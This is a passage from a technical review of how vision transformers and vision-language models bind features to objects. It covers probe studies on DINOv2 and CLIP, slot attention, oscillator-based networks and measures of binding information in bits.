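Li and colleagues showed this confusion with a test picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as the red car bodies and the red hull. In the middle layers, it increasingly grouped patches by object. In later layers, it began to group all the red cars together.

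A simpler picture, with two identical cars and a boat, showed the same progression. Before layer 12 of 24, the probe correctly scored most pairs of patches from different objects near 0. In later layers, it got better at joining patches within each car but also began to join the two cars. By the last layer, many pairs with one patch from each car scored close to 1.

The network can distinguish identical cars only by their position, since without it two patches with the same pixels would have identical tokens at every layer. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read each patch's coordinates and found that the error rose markedly at layer 21. They suggest that the network uses position to separate objects and discards it once it is no longer needed. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test whether restoring the position information would make the network separate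 the cars again.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues placed four copies of a car so that the grid cut each one in the same way. They then subtracted the token for each patch of the first car from the corresponding token for each of the other cars. Because corresponding patches look the same, the subtraction should remove most of what they have in common and leave whatever distinguishes the individual cars. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars, along just three directions. The researchers take this as evidence of a compact code for object identity. But each car was also in a different location, so a code for location alone could produce the same clusters.

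These tests use very few pictures, but together with Singal's same-class gap they make it fairly credible that late layers lose information about individual objects. The high accuracy on ADE20K is compatible with this, because relatively few pairs of patches in ordinary photographs come from two objects that look the same.

### Shuffling the binding component

Li and colleagues first tested whether the network uses this information by comparing the probe's scores with the next layer's attention weights in the two-car picture. The correlations in two middle layers were 0.163 and 0.201, so the scores accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in attention. A weak correlation is unsurprising because attention has other functions.

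They then altered the tokens at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where the probe worked best. They multiplied each token by the probe's matrix $W$ to get what they call its binding component, and shuffled these components among the image's patches. They trained new linear readouts on the altered tokens for two tasks. *Semantic segmentation* labels every patch with a class, and *instance segmentation* also separates individual objects. The score for both is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the area they cover together, averaged over regions.

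| Share of components shuffled | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| half | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| all | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |

The training loss measures how badly the network matches different views of one picture. The loss rises when the information is shuffled, which suggests that the information helps with the network's original task.

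The researchers also tried to improve the grouping. They used the true object outlines to mix each patch's component with the average for its object. When they replaced the component entirely with the average, instance segmentation rose to 37.02% and semantic segmentation fell slightly to 43.59%. It makes sense that information about individual objects would help only the task that has to separate them. But the gain was under two points, even though the outlines contain the answer to that task.

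Li and colleagues say that they do not establish a causal relationship between binding and performance on downstream tasks. The shuffling was an intervention and it lowered performance, but it may have removed more than binding. The method assumes that $W$ separates binding from everything else in the token, whereas a matrix trained to recognise patches of one object may also pick up their colour, texture or class. Semantic segmentation does not require separating one car from another, yet it lost about 11% of its score, compared with about 20% for instance segmentation. The shuffling therefore probably damaged other information too. Shuffling an equally large part of the token that is unrelated to grouping would give a baseline for the damage.

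The rise in the training loss is better evidence that the network uses the information, because the loss comes from the network's own output and not from newly trained readouts. But almost any disruption of the tokens could raise the loss.

### Following a contour

A network needs some cue to determine which patches belong together. The Gestalt psychologists proposed several, including similarity, proximity and *continuity*, the tendency to see elements that form a smooth curve as parts of one object. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested the role of continuity in seven vision transformers.

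Each picture contained two copies of a randomly shaped blob, identical in colour and shape and placed 5 to 12 pixels apart. The copies could not be distinguished by similarity, and the narrow gap made proximity less reliable. A second set of pictures used open curves instead of blobs. The researchers trained quadratic probes on the intact pictures, then tested them on two kinds of scrambled picture. For one kind, they rotated each patch of an object in place by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and for the other, they shuffled the patches among the object's positions but kept them upright. Both changes break the outline while preserving the patches' contents and the area they cover.

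DINOv2's best accuracy on the blobs was 98.7% with intact outlines and 87.2% with scrambled ones. On the curves, it was 97.3% and 80.7%. Accuracy dropped in all seven networks, by between 6.1 and 16.6 points. Since guessing would be right about half the time, much of the accuracy must come from cues other than continuity. The drop may somewhat overstate the role of continuity, because the probes were trained only on intact shapes.

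A masked autoencoder had the highest score on the blobs, 99.0%, but another scored lowest on the photographs used by Li and colleagues. The two networks differ in size, and the newer study trained its probes on blobs instead of photographs. A likely explanation is that filling in missing pixels teaches a network to continue edges, which is enough to group a plain blob but not a person in patterned clothes.

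Tartaglini and Lepori next looked for the parts of the networks that follow outlines. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel, and these networks have 144 heads in total. The researchers took one patch on a blob's edge and moved it gradually through the position at which it completed the outline. At each displacement $t$, they measured how strongly the neighbouring edge patches attended to it, and compared this with a version in which they had rotated the patch by a quarter turn:

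$$S(t)=\max\left(1,\ \frac{\text{attention to the patch as it is}}{\text{attention to the patch when rotated}}\right).$$

A value of 8 at $t=0$ would mean that a head attends eight times as strongly to a patch that completes the outline as to the same pixels turned sideways. Some heads showed a clear peak at $t=0$ that faded as the patch moved out of line. These heads were mostly in the first four layers. Largely the same heads responded to blobs, curves and the outlines of photographed objects, with an average correlation of 0.66 between data sets. In untrained networks, no head beyond the first layer showed this preference.

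To test whether these heads contribute to grouping, the researchers replaced the output of each of the five most sensitive ones with its average, so that it no longer varied with the picture. Probe accuracy in later layers then fell more for intact shapes than for scrambled ones. In at least one layer of each network, this difference was typically larger than when they disabled random heads from the same layers. Choosing the best layer in each network makes a positive result more likely, and Tartaglini and Lepori call the findings "somewhat preliminary". It is still unknown whether the networks would also recognise objects less well without these heads.

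### Slots that compete for patches

The networks described so far learned grouping as a by-product of another task. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) instead built grouping into the network's design. Their network has a small number of vectors called *slots*, each meant to end up representing one object.

A convolutional network first turns the picture into a grid of vectors $x_i$ that include information about position. The slots $s_j$ start as random vectors drawn from one shared distribution, so no slot is reserved for cubes or for the left side of the picture. The slots must start out different, because two equal slots would receive the same updates and stay equal.

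In each round, every slot produces a query and every grid position a key and a value, as in ordinary attention. The difference lies in how the weights add up. If $m_{ij}$ is the match between position $i$ and slot $j$, the weight is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(m_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(m_{il})},$$

where the sum runs over the *slots*. Each position therefore has a total weight of one to divide among them. If its matches with two slots are 2 and 0, the first slot gets 88% of the position and the second gets 12%. Had the weights added up to one over the positions instead, as they do in ordinary attention, both slots could have concentrated on the same object.

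Each slot then takes an average of the values, weighted by its share of each position:

$$u_j=\frac{\sum_i a_{ij}v_i}{\sum_i a_{ij}}.$$

A small learned network combines this average with the slot's previous vector to produce the new one. A slot that happened to match one object slightly better now resembles it more, so it receives a larger share of that object in the next round. The process is much like k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns points to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. Three rounds were enough in training, and slots usually settled on individual objects by the second.

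The network learns to separate objects without labels showing where they are. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, the masks compete for every pixel, and the network uses them to combine the pictures. Training adjusts the whole system to reproduce the original picture. Each slot has limited capacity, which favors using it for one coherent region.

On computer-generated scenes with up to six simple solid objects, the masks scored 98.8% for agreement with the true objects, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The method depends partly on colour. It scored 91.3% on coloured flat shapes, but 69.4% on white shapes against black. On a third set, made of small block figures, the model split the pictures into stripes in one of five training runs, and the reported average of 99.5% excludes that run. Locatello and colleagues also expected the method to struggle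 with complicated backgrounds and textures, because a system trained to reproduce pixels has to use much of its capacity on such detail. Later versions reduced this problem by reconstructing the features of a trained network such as DINO instead of the pixels.

### Grouping by synchrony

Another line of work uses von der Malsburg's idea that units representing the same object fire in synchrony. Engineers can build networks that work this way whether or not the brain does. *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics* (2025) gives each unit a complex number, which has a size and an angle. The size can represent how strongly a feature is present, and units that share an angle, or phase, belong to the same object.

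The Kuramoto model, from physics, describes how such phases come to agree. If oscillator $i$ has phase $\theta_i$ and its own natural speed $\omega_i$, then its phase changes at the rate

$$\dot\theta_i=\omega_i+\sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

When the connection $J_{ij}$ is positive, an oscillator that lags a quarter turn behind its neighbour speeds up, and this effect vanishes once their phases are aligned. A negative connection pushes their phases apart. With positive connections within objects and negative ones between objects, each object would settle on its own phase.

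Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, made this the basic operation of a deep network called AKOrN. Each oscillator is a vector $x_i$ of length one, which can point in more directions than a single angle allows. In every step, the network adds up the pull from the image features $c_i$ and from the connected oscillators, keeps only the part that turns the vector, and rescales the result to length one:

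$$x_i\leftarrow\Pi\Big[x_i+\gamma\Big(\Omega_i x_i+\mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(c_i+\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\Omega_i$ sets the oscillator's own rotation, $\mathrm{Proj}$ keeps only the part of the update that turns the oscillator, $\Pi$ rescales the result to unit length, and $\gamma$ is the step size. In the most successful version, attention supplies the connections $J_{ij}$, so they depend on the image. After several steps, the network computes weighted sums of the oscillators and passes on the *lengths* of these sums. Two aligned oscillators add up to a vector of length 2 and two opposed ones cancel, so the lengths depend on how closely the oscillators align but not on the direction they share.

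The researchers trained the network to match altered versions of the same picture, then clustered its final features and compared the clusters with the true objects. On CLEVRTex, a set of generated scenes with complicated textures, AKOrN scored 88.5% on the agreement measure, compared with 62.4% for the original slot attention and 92.9% for the best slot-based method. On how closely the clusters fit the objects' outlines, AKOrN scored 59.7% and the best slot-based method 68.7%. On photographs, AKOrN's clusters matched objects better than those of DINO or a masked autoencoder, although a recent slot-based method beat it on COCO.

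A comparison network with the same repeated attention but no oscillators did worse on every data set, so the oscillators evidently help. But a separate clustering procedure identified the objects, using features computed from the oscillators rather than the oscillators' phases. The results therefore show that synchronisation makes a network's features correspond more closely to objects, without showing that the network itself determines which object a unit belongs to.

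Fixing the length of every oscillator at one also has a drawback, as Miyato and colleagues acknowledge. The vector can turn but not shrink, so a single oscillator cannot represent the absence of a feature. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (Fanaskov and Oseledets, 2025) proposes combining oscillators with ordinary units, which would carry the strength of a response while the oscillators control the exchange of information. The paper offers a mathematical framework, so how well this combination would group objects in photographs remains to be tested.

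### Whether such designs are still needed

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the original aim of slot-based research, to represent each object separately, has largely been met by other means. Segmentation models such as Segment Anything (SAM) and HQES can outline nearly everything in a picture. One can then cut out each object, place it on a grey background and give it to an ordinary network by itself, which leaves little opportunity for features from different objects to mix.

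MOVi-E consists of generated scenes with 11 to 23 realistic objects. On these scenes, the masks of the best slot-based method overlapped the true objects by 29.9% on average, compared with 63.8% for HQES and 69.7% for SAM. These two segmentation models had not been trained on MOVi-E scenes.

However, the segmentation models learned from images with outlined objects, about 151,000 for HQES and 11 million for SAM, whereas slot methods try to discover objects without outlines. The comparison settles which tool an engineer should use to find objects, but it provides little evidence about how a system could learn what an object is without being shown. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that there is no good reason to insist on learning from unlabelled still images. Infants don't learn that way either, since they can also use motion and depth. This is a fair point about slot attention as a model of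 development, though infants don't have outlines drawn by people.

Separating the objects also doesn't determine which one matters for the task. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, such as a land bird over water. CLIP's accuracy on the hardest group of pictures was 83.6%. With HQES cut-outs, it rose to 96.0% when the experimenters used the correct label to select the cut-out, but only to 86.8% when the system used the classifiers' confidence. On another set with mixed-up backgrounds, selecting the cut-out without the label gave CLIP lower accuracy (88.6%) than using the whole picture (91.9%).

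They also found little evidence for some of the benefits researchers often claim for object-centred designs, such as learning from fewer examples. Li and colleagues found that ordinary transformers already group patches to some extent, so they suggest strengthening this ability through the training objective or small changes to the design, rather than adding slots. Such a change would have to keep individual objects distinct into the late layers, where DINOv2 now merges identical cars.

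## Which attributes belong to which object

A network that has correctly grouped the patches of two cars may still not represent which car is red. Huang and colleagues measure information about such pairings in bits, so one can compare different vectors, networks and kinds of picture.

### Binding information

The feature code $F$ records which features a picture contains, and the object code $O$ records which combinations of them it contains. Before anyone looks at a picture, its object code is uncertain. The *entropy* $H(O)$ measures this uncertainty in bits. For $N$ equally likely codes it is $\log_2 N$, so eight equally likely codes have an entropy of 3 bits. If $Z$ is a vector or set of vectors from the network, $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $Z$. The *binding information* in $Z$ is the difference:

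$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z).$$

Some of this comes from the features alone, since a picture without any blue cannot contain a blue square. Because the object code determines the feature code, one can subtract the information about features and keep the rest:

$$I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z).$$

Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a red square with a blue circle, a red circle with a blue square, a red square alone or a blue circle alone. $H(O)$ is then 2 bits. A perfect list of features identifies either single object but is the same for both two-object scenes. The list therefore provides 1.5 bits, and the missing half bit is information about which color goes with which shape.

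The researchers must choose the features and their values in advance, which they count as a limitation. The scheme can handle separate values such as "red" and "blue" but not yet a continuous range of hues. The object code also records only whether a kind of object is present, so two identical red squares are coded the same as one unless the vocabulary includes location.

### Turning a probe's errors into bits

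Nobody can compute $H(O\mid Z)$ exactly for a real network, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with a probe. The probe assigns a probability $q(o\mid z)$ to each possible object code, and its loss on a picture is $-\log_2 q$ for the correct code. If it gives the correct code a probability of 1/8, for example, the loss is 3 bits. The average loss $L$ has two parts:

$$L=H(O\mid Z)+D(p\,\|\,q)\ \ge\ H(O\mid Z).$$

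Here $D$ measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the best possible ones, $p$, and it is never negative. Subtracting the loss from $H(O)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the binding information. If 10 bits of uncertainty remain and the probe's loss is 12 bits, the estimate is 2 bits too low.

There are far too many object codes to consider one by one, so the researchers trained a separate probe to predict whether each possible object, such as a red square or a red circle, is present. Each probe also receives the correct answers for the earlier objects, and the total loss is the sum of the probes' losses. The earlier answers help because the entries of the code depend on one another. For example, if every picture contains exactly eighteen objects and eighteen have already been marked present, the rest must be absent. When the researchers withheld these answers, the total loss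 of their quadratic probes rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

The estimate of the information *beyond* features may not be a lower bound, because it adds back the loss of a separate feature probe. A poor feature probe makes the estimate too high, while a poor object probe makes it too low.

### Eighteen coloured shapes

The main test, ColorShape, uses eight colours and eight shapes, which make 64 kinds of object. For each picture, Huang and colleagues picked six colours and six shapes at random. They then picked 18 of the 36 possible combinations, making sure that every chosen colour and shape appeared, and placed the objects at random without overlap.

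There are 28 ways to choose six colours from eight and 28 ways to choose six shapes, which makes 784 feature codes. The researchers reserved 131 of them for testing, so $H(F)=\log_2 131=7.0$ bits. Each feature code allows 8,058,525,440 ways to choose the eighteen objects, which adds 32.9 bits and brings $H(O)$ to 39.9. A perfect list of features would provide only 7.0 of the 39.9 bits.

The researchers read the summary token of DINOv2-Large with linear probes, quadratic probes and four-layer networks. They read the last layer's patch tokens with an attention probe, which learns a query for each question, weights every patch token by how well it matches the query, and applies a quadratic readout to the weighted average.

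| Vectors | Probe | Loss (bits) | Binding information (bits) | Share of $H(O)$ | Share of what features leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | linear | 34.2 | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | quadratic | 22.0 | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | four-layer network | 20.6 | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Patch tokens | attention | 3.1 | 36.8 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

Always answering "absent" gets 18 of the 64 questions about a picture wrong. The linear probes get about 11 wrong, the quadratic probes and four-layer networks get between six and seven wrong, and the attention probes get fewer than one wrong.

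Most of the information the summary token loses is about which features belong to which object. It retains the features themselves almost as well as the patch tokens do. The best probes on the summary token made 91.2% fewer errors about features than a constant answer would, compared with 91.6% for the patch tokens.

The four-layer networks have about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probes but recovered only 1.5 bits more. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the readable information in the summary token is quadratic. They also made the quadratic probes share weights, so every question about a red object used the same weights for red, and every question about a square used the same weights for square. The loss rose by only 2.4 bits, which suggests that the token combines colour and shape in a fairly regular way.

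This seems to conflict with the work of Uselis and colleagues, who could not use products of attribute vectors to predict which objects CLIP's and DINOv2's vectors represent. But reading a vector is easier than predicting it, because a probe can discard the parts of the vector that don't help. The ColorShape test pictures also contained new sets of familiar kinds of object, so the probes had been trained on examples of every colour with every shape.

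The linear result of 0.8%, or 0.3 bits, is probably too low. Taken at face value, it would mean that the summary token is an almost pure bag of features. Huang and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the feature information that *quadratic* probes could read. Subtracting what linear probes could read instead leaves 3.1 bits. The linear probes also lose bits if they fail to learn the rules for composing the pictures. A probe that did not use the picture and gave every object its average probability of 28% would have a loss of 54.9 bits and therefore score −15 bits.

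The accuracy of the linear probes also suggests that they pick up some information about objects. Someone who knew only the features could rule out 28 objects but would have to guess about the other 36. Half of those are present, so about 18 guesses would be wrong, whereas the linear probes made only 11 errors. Keeping count of the objects in earlier answers would prevent some wrong guesses, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

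### One vector, two readers

The same vector can look like a bag of features with one probe and a set of bound objects with another. Suppose, for example, that every picture has one object on the left and one on the right. One is red and the other blue, and one is a square and the other a circle. A network might record a number $x$ that is +1 if the red object is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and a number $y$ that does the same for the square. The red object is the square exactly when $x$ and $y$ match, so the product $xy$ is +1 for a red square and −1 for a red circle.

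A linear probe on a vector $(x, y)$ can only compute a score of the form $ax+by+c$. Pictures with a red square have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and pictures with a red circle have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average score is $c$ for both groups, so no threshold can separate them. A probe that multiplies $x$ and $y$ separates them perfectly.

Ordinary information theory doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines *usable* information as the reduction in loss that a given family of predictors can achieve. An encrypted message contains as much usable information as the plain text for a reader with unlimited computing power, but almost none for someone who cannot decrypt it. Decryption can therefore add a great deal of usable information even though it adds no information in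 the ordinary sense.

The same is true of a network's layers. Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can contain more binding information than the one before it, so the pixels contain at least as much as any later layer. Even the summary token might contain all 39.9 bits, because if no two pictures with different objects produce exactly the same vector, a reader with unlimited memory could look up the answer. The figures of 48.5% and 92.2% are best understood as measures of what these particular probes could use. Huang and colleagues caution that the network's later stages may be able to use less.

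How much a probe can recover from one vector also seems to depend on the number of objects. In pictures of two objects, Uselis and colleagues edited the whole-image vector by subtracting the average vector for one object and adding the average for another. Probes read the edited scene with 94 to 98% accuracy in CLIP and DINO. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear probes can recover which attribute belongs to which object from CLIP's image vectors. With eighteen objects, even a four-layer network recovers less than half of the information from DINOv2's summary token. The contrast is large, though the studies use different pictures and measures.

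*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) used even more crowded pictures. Each contained a small target, either a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these shared the target's colour and others its shape. A probe had to classify the target's colour and shape. For many pictures, the researchers also made altered versions in which they swapped the target's colour, shape or both with those of other objects. This changed the correct answer but kept the same number of objects of each colour and each shape.

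A probe got credit only if it was right about both pictures of a pair, which would happen by chance 2.8% of the time. Probes on SigLIP's summary token scored 3.2%, and probes on the average of its patch tokens scored 3.5%. A readout that learned which patch tokens to attend to scored 93.5%. All three were at least 99.6% accurate when the target was alone, so the low scores were not due to trouble recognising the colours and shapes.

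Probes on a single vector seem to have relied on feature counts instead. Increasing the number of objects that shared the target's shape from one to three raised the averaged-token probe's accuracy by 28.4 points. Adding two objects with the other possible target shape lowered it by 24.9 points.

Averaging makes the target hard to read because each patch contributes so little. If an edit changes $M$ of $N$ tokens by an average amount $\Delta$ and leaves the others alone, the overall average changes by

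$$\frac{M}{N}\,\Delta.$$

SigLIP has 729 patch tokens here, and the target covers four to nine patches. The average therefore changes only about 1% as much as the affected tokens do, and dozens of irrelevant objects also change it from picture to picture.

### More attributes, hidden objects and photographs

Huang and colleagues also varied the pictures. For these comparisons, they gave the probes the summary token joined to the average of all the patch tokens, so the probes could not select individual patches.

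In the CLIP experiments, the number of colours and the number of shapes each rose from one to seven, and the number of possible pairings rose from 1 to about $2^{43}$. Probes recovered a smaller share of the binding information that the features alone don't provide, but this share fell far more slowly than the number of pairings grew. The maximum number of objects per picture also rose, so the decline may come as much from crowding as from the added colours and shapes.

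To study occlusion, they used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects, and lowered the camera so that objects hid one another more. The share recovered from DINOv2-Large fell from 58.7% with the highest camera to 45.0% with the lowest. Some of this loss may come from the images rather than the network, because no reader can recover a shape or colour that is out of sight. In one example picture, a grey cube is almost entirely hidden behind a red one.

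For photographs, they used Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled objects and their attributes. They paired the 20 most frequent kinds of object with either 20 colours or 20 common attributes of any sort. The table gives the share of the binding information beyond features.

| Network | Coloured shapes | CLEVR | Photographs: colours | Photographs: common attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
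| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP, 224-pixel images | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP, 336-pixel images | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

The researchers conclude that the networks bind features about as well in photographs as in artificial pictures. This conclusion depends on an estimate of how uncertain the pairings are, which assumes that the objects in a photograph occur independently. But some objects, such as green grass and blue sky, often appear together. A probe that learned such regularities would have a lower loss, and the method would wrongly attribute all of that improvement to binding information in the network.

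CLIP leads DINOv2 on three of the four sets, possibly because training on captions rewards it for encoding what the captions mention in a single vector. The ranking is weak evidence about the patch tokens. On Michalkiewicz and colleagues' crowded pictures, probes on CLIP's summary token scored at most 8.7%, while the attention readout reached 99.2% on its patch tokens. Higher resolution also helps, most clearly with the coloured shapes, where it raised CLIP's score by 8.7 points.

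### What location contributes

The attention probe seems to distinguish the objects in ColorShape by their location. When the object in question was present, the highest attention weight almost always fell on one of its patches.

An image already provides some of this separation by showing different things in different places. A single patch may show only part of an object's outline, so the network also gathers information about the whole object into a few tokens. Testing the same probe on an early layer or an untrained network would show how much of the 92.2% depends on this gathering.

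Whatever reads the tokens still has to select the right ones, and the experimenters helped their probes considerably to do this. Huang and colleagues used labelled pictures to train a separate query for every kind of object. Michalkiewicz and colleagues gave their readout no information about locations, but its targets in the crowded pictures were always of the same six kinds.

Selection is harder when it depends on a question. Michalkiewicz and colleagues took photographs containing two objects of the same category in different colours and asked for the colour of each, for example the animal above and the animal below. Probes given the question alone got both colours right for 2.3% of the pairs, and adding a vector for the whole image raised this only to about 4%. When the question determined which patches to attend to, the score rose to 17.0%. A readout that received the object's true location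 reached 33.0%.

The researchers attribute much of the remaining error to unreliable labels and objects with ambiguous colours. But the 33.0% figure may not measure the original patch tokens. The main text describes averaging the tokens inside the object's box, while the appendix describes cropping the box and enlarging it to full size, which would give the network a new and easier picture.

The patch tokens therefore solve part of the binding problem. They keep an object's attributes together in a form that a fairly simple probe can use, but whatever reads the tokens must still find the ones that belong to the relevant object.

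Vision transformers seem to do some of this selection internally. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) compares pairs of patches from the same object with pairs from two objects of the same category, matched for distance and direction. Across eight networks, token similarity ranked a same-object pair above a different-object pair 55 to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best measures based on queries, keys and attention weights did so 62 to 81% of the time.

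The researchers then studied one attention head of DINOv2 in detail. For each patch $i$, they computed the average position from which it takes in information, which they call its *address*:

$$\mu_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the position of patch $j$ and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one over the patches. Different body parts of one person tended to share an address, so addresses distinguished one person from another with a score of 93.5%. When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra into a picture, each copy had its own address. Moving one copy moved its address, while the other's hardly changed.

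This happened in layer 10 of 12, although Li and colleagues found that a probe on the tokens tends to merge identical objects in late layers. The two results are compatible if the tokens become alike while some attention heads still distinguish the objects. The researchers could also redirect the head to another object by changing the part of the query that selects a region. This shows what controls where the head attends, but it doesn't show that the network needs the head to recognise the objects.

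Location alone cannot identify an object that moves. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a ball hidden under one of three identical cups. To follow the ball as the cups change places, an observer has to keep track of which cup is which.

In many vision-language models, a language model reads the patch tokens. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that these systems typically convert the tokens into a form the language model can process, without any component designed for binding. The language model's attention then has to match each colour to the right object rather than its neighbour, which should become harder with more objects and more varied attributes.

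## Matching images to sentences: where attributes get swapped

Many vision-language models pass an image's patch tokens to a language model, but CLIP compares a picture with a caption using just one vector for each. One network turns the picture into a vector $v$, another turns the caption into a vector $t$ of the same length, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}.$$

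Suppose the picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere. If the image and text networks both produce pure bags of features, the captions "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" have the same vector, so they get the same score.

The scores can also tie when both networks record the pairing. Suppose the first four numbers in each vector stand for red, blue, cube and sphere. Each network adds a number that is +1 if the cube is red and −1 if the cube is blue, but the image network puts it in fifth place and the text network in sixth. The picture's vector is then (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), the correct caption's is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1) and the swapped caption's is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1). The picture has the same cosine, 4/5, with both captions, even though a probe could read the pairing from any of the three vectors.

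CLIP's training does little to make the two networks store the pairing of colours with shapes in the same place. The wrong captions in training usually describe quite different scenes, such as a dog on a beach or a plate of pasta, so a list of features is enough to reject them. Captions that differ from the right one only in which colour goes with which shape are very rare.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew attention to this weakness in 2023 with ARO, a benchmark of photographs with correct captions and wrong ones that rearrange the attributes, relations or word order. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, by Darina Koishigarina, Arnas Uselis and Seong Joon Oh, gives CLIP's accuracy on the benchmark as 63% for both attributes and relations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also retrained CLIP with rearranged captions as wrong answers, and the resulting model,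 NegCLIP, scored 71% for attributes and 81% for relations. Lewis and colleagues (2024) used scenes with two objects to test whether CLIP could also handle new combinations of attributes, and found that it had difficulty.

A wrong caption for a photograph can be implausible enough to reject without seeing the picture, as "white grass and a green horse" would be. Artificial scenes avoid this problem because any colour can go with any object. Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLIP on choosing between correct and swapped captions for such scenes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and CLIP was right 56% of the time for simple solid objects and 50 to 51% for two sets of animal pictures.

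### What the comparison loses

To find out where CLIP loses the pairing of attributes with objects, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes separately on its image vectors and text vectors. Each probe predicted the colour of one object, such as the cube, in a scene with two objects. On the simple solids, the probes were right for 96% of the pictures and 100% of the captions. The researchers compare this with 12% for guessing among eight colours, but a fairer baseline is about 50%, because a vector that only listed the features in the scene would already narrow the choice to two colours.

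As a control, the researchers trained CLIP's networks from scratch to identify only which attributes were present. Probes on these networks still scored 66% for pictures and 85% for captions, so some information about the pairing can remain even when training doesn't reward it. CLIP's own vectors for pictures clearly contain more of this information. As they added objects, accuracy fell to around 60% for pictures but stayed above 80% for captions.

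They also filled pictures with green spheres and red cubes and trained a probe to detect a single red sphere among them. The probe was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while matching the pictures to captions did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that the image vector is more than a bag of features. But a probe could also pass this test if the vector only recorded how many objects had each feature, because red objects outnumber cubes by one when the red sphere is present and equal them when it is absent. When Michalkiewicz and colleagues kept such counts fixed in crowded pictures, probes on a single vector mostly failed. The evidence for binding in CLIP's image vectors is therefore much stronger for two objects than for dozens.

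If both vectors contain the pairing but in different places, rearranging one of them should repair the comparison. In the worked example, a matrix that moves the caption's sixth number to fifth place raises the correct caption's cosine to 1 and lowers the swapped caption's to 3/5. Koishigarina and colleagues tried this with CLIP, leaving both networks unchanged. They trained a matrix $A$, using swapped captions as wrong answers, and used $At$ instead of $t$ in the comparison. On the artificial scenes, accuracy in choosing between correct and swapped captions rose to between 94% and 97%.

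The matrix also made picture and caption vectors store the pairing more similarly. Cosine similarities between the weights of the picture and caption probes rose from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78. The gains on photographs were smaller. Accuracy on ARO's attribute test rose from 63% to 69%, close to NegCLIP's 71%, but CLIP became slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

### Why the two networks disagree

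Uselis and colleagues suggest a deeper reason for the mismatch in their 2026 study of how such models combine concepts. If both networks used a simple rule to build the vector for a blue cube from those for blue and cube, they would probably learn the same rule, and their vectors would match even for objects that neither had seen. If each network instead stores its combinations one by one, nothing ensures that their vectors will match for a new combination. The researchers could not find a simple rule in CLIP, since predictors given only lists of attributes failed to identify which unfamiliar objects its vectors represented. They say this may explain the failure to match pictures with captions.

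The success of a single matrix does not necessarily contradict this, even though a matrix is a very simple rule. The simple solids come in only eight colours and three shapes, which makes 24 combinations. A scene's vector is roughly the sum of its objects' vectors, so a matrix with 768 rows and columns could match up the 24 object vectors one at a time without learning anything about new combinations. Koishigarina and colleagues note that their test measures only caption matching, while Lewis and colleagues' test also measures generalisation to new combinations. Testing the matrix on combinations missing from its training would show whether it had learned a general rule.

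Models that compare single vectors can still preserve which attributes belong to which object. The small transformers that Uselis and colleagues trained, which learned to handle unfamiliar objects, worked in pairs whose vectors were compared by cosine, as in CLIP. Each pair had to score the objects in a scene higher than objects made by swapping their attributes. Across about 500 such models, those whose vectors fitted the product formula better tended to do better on unfamiliar objects. Their task was easier than CLIP's because one network received the scene as a list of symbols and the other received a single object or attribute. The researchers report similar results when the scene network received pixels, but they did not train either network on ordinary captions.

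### Models that describe pictures in words

A language model that receives an image as patch tokens does not have to compress the whole scene into one vector, but it can still confuse objects. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) found this confusion in GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores describe the field in 2024.

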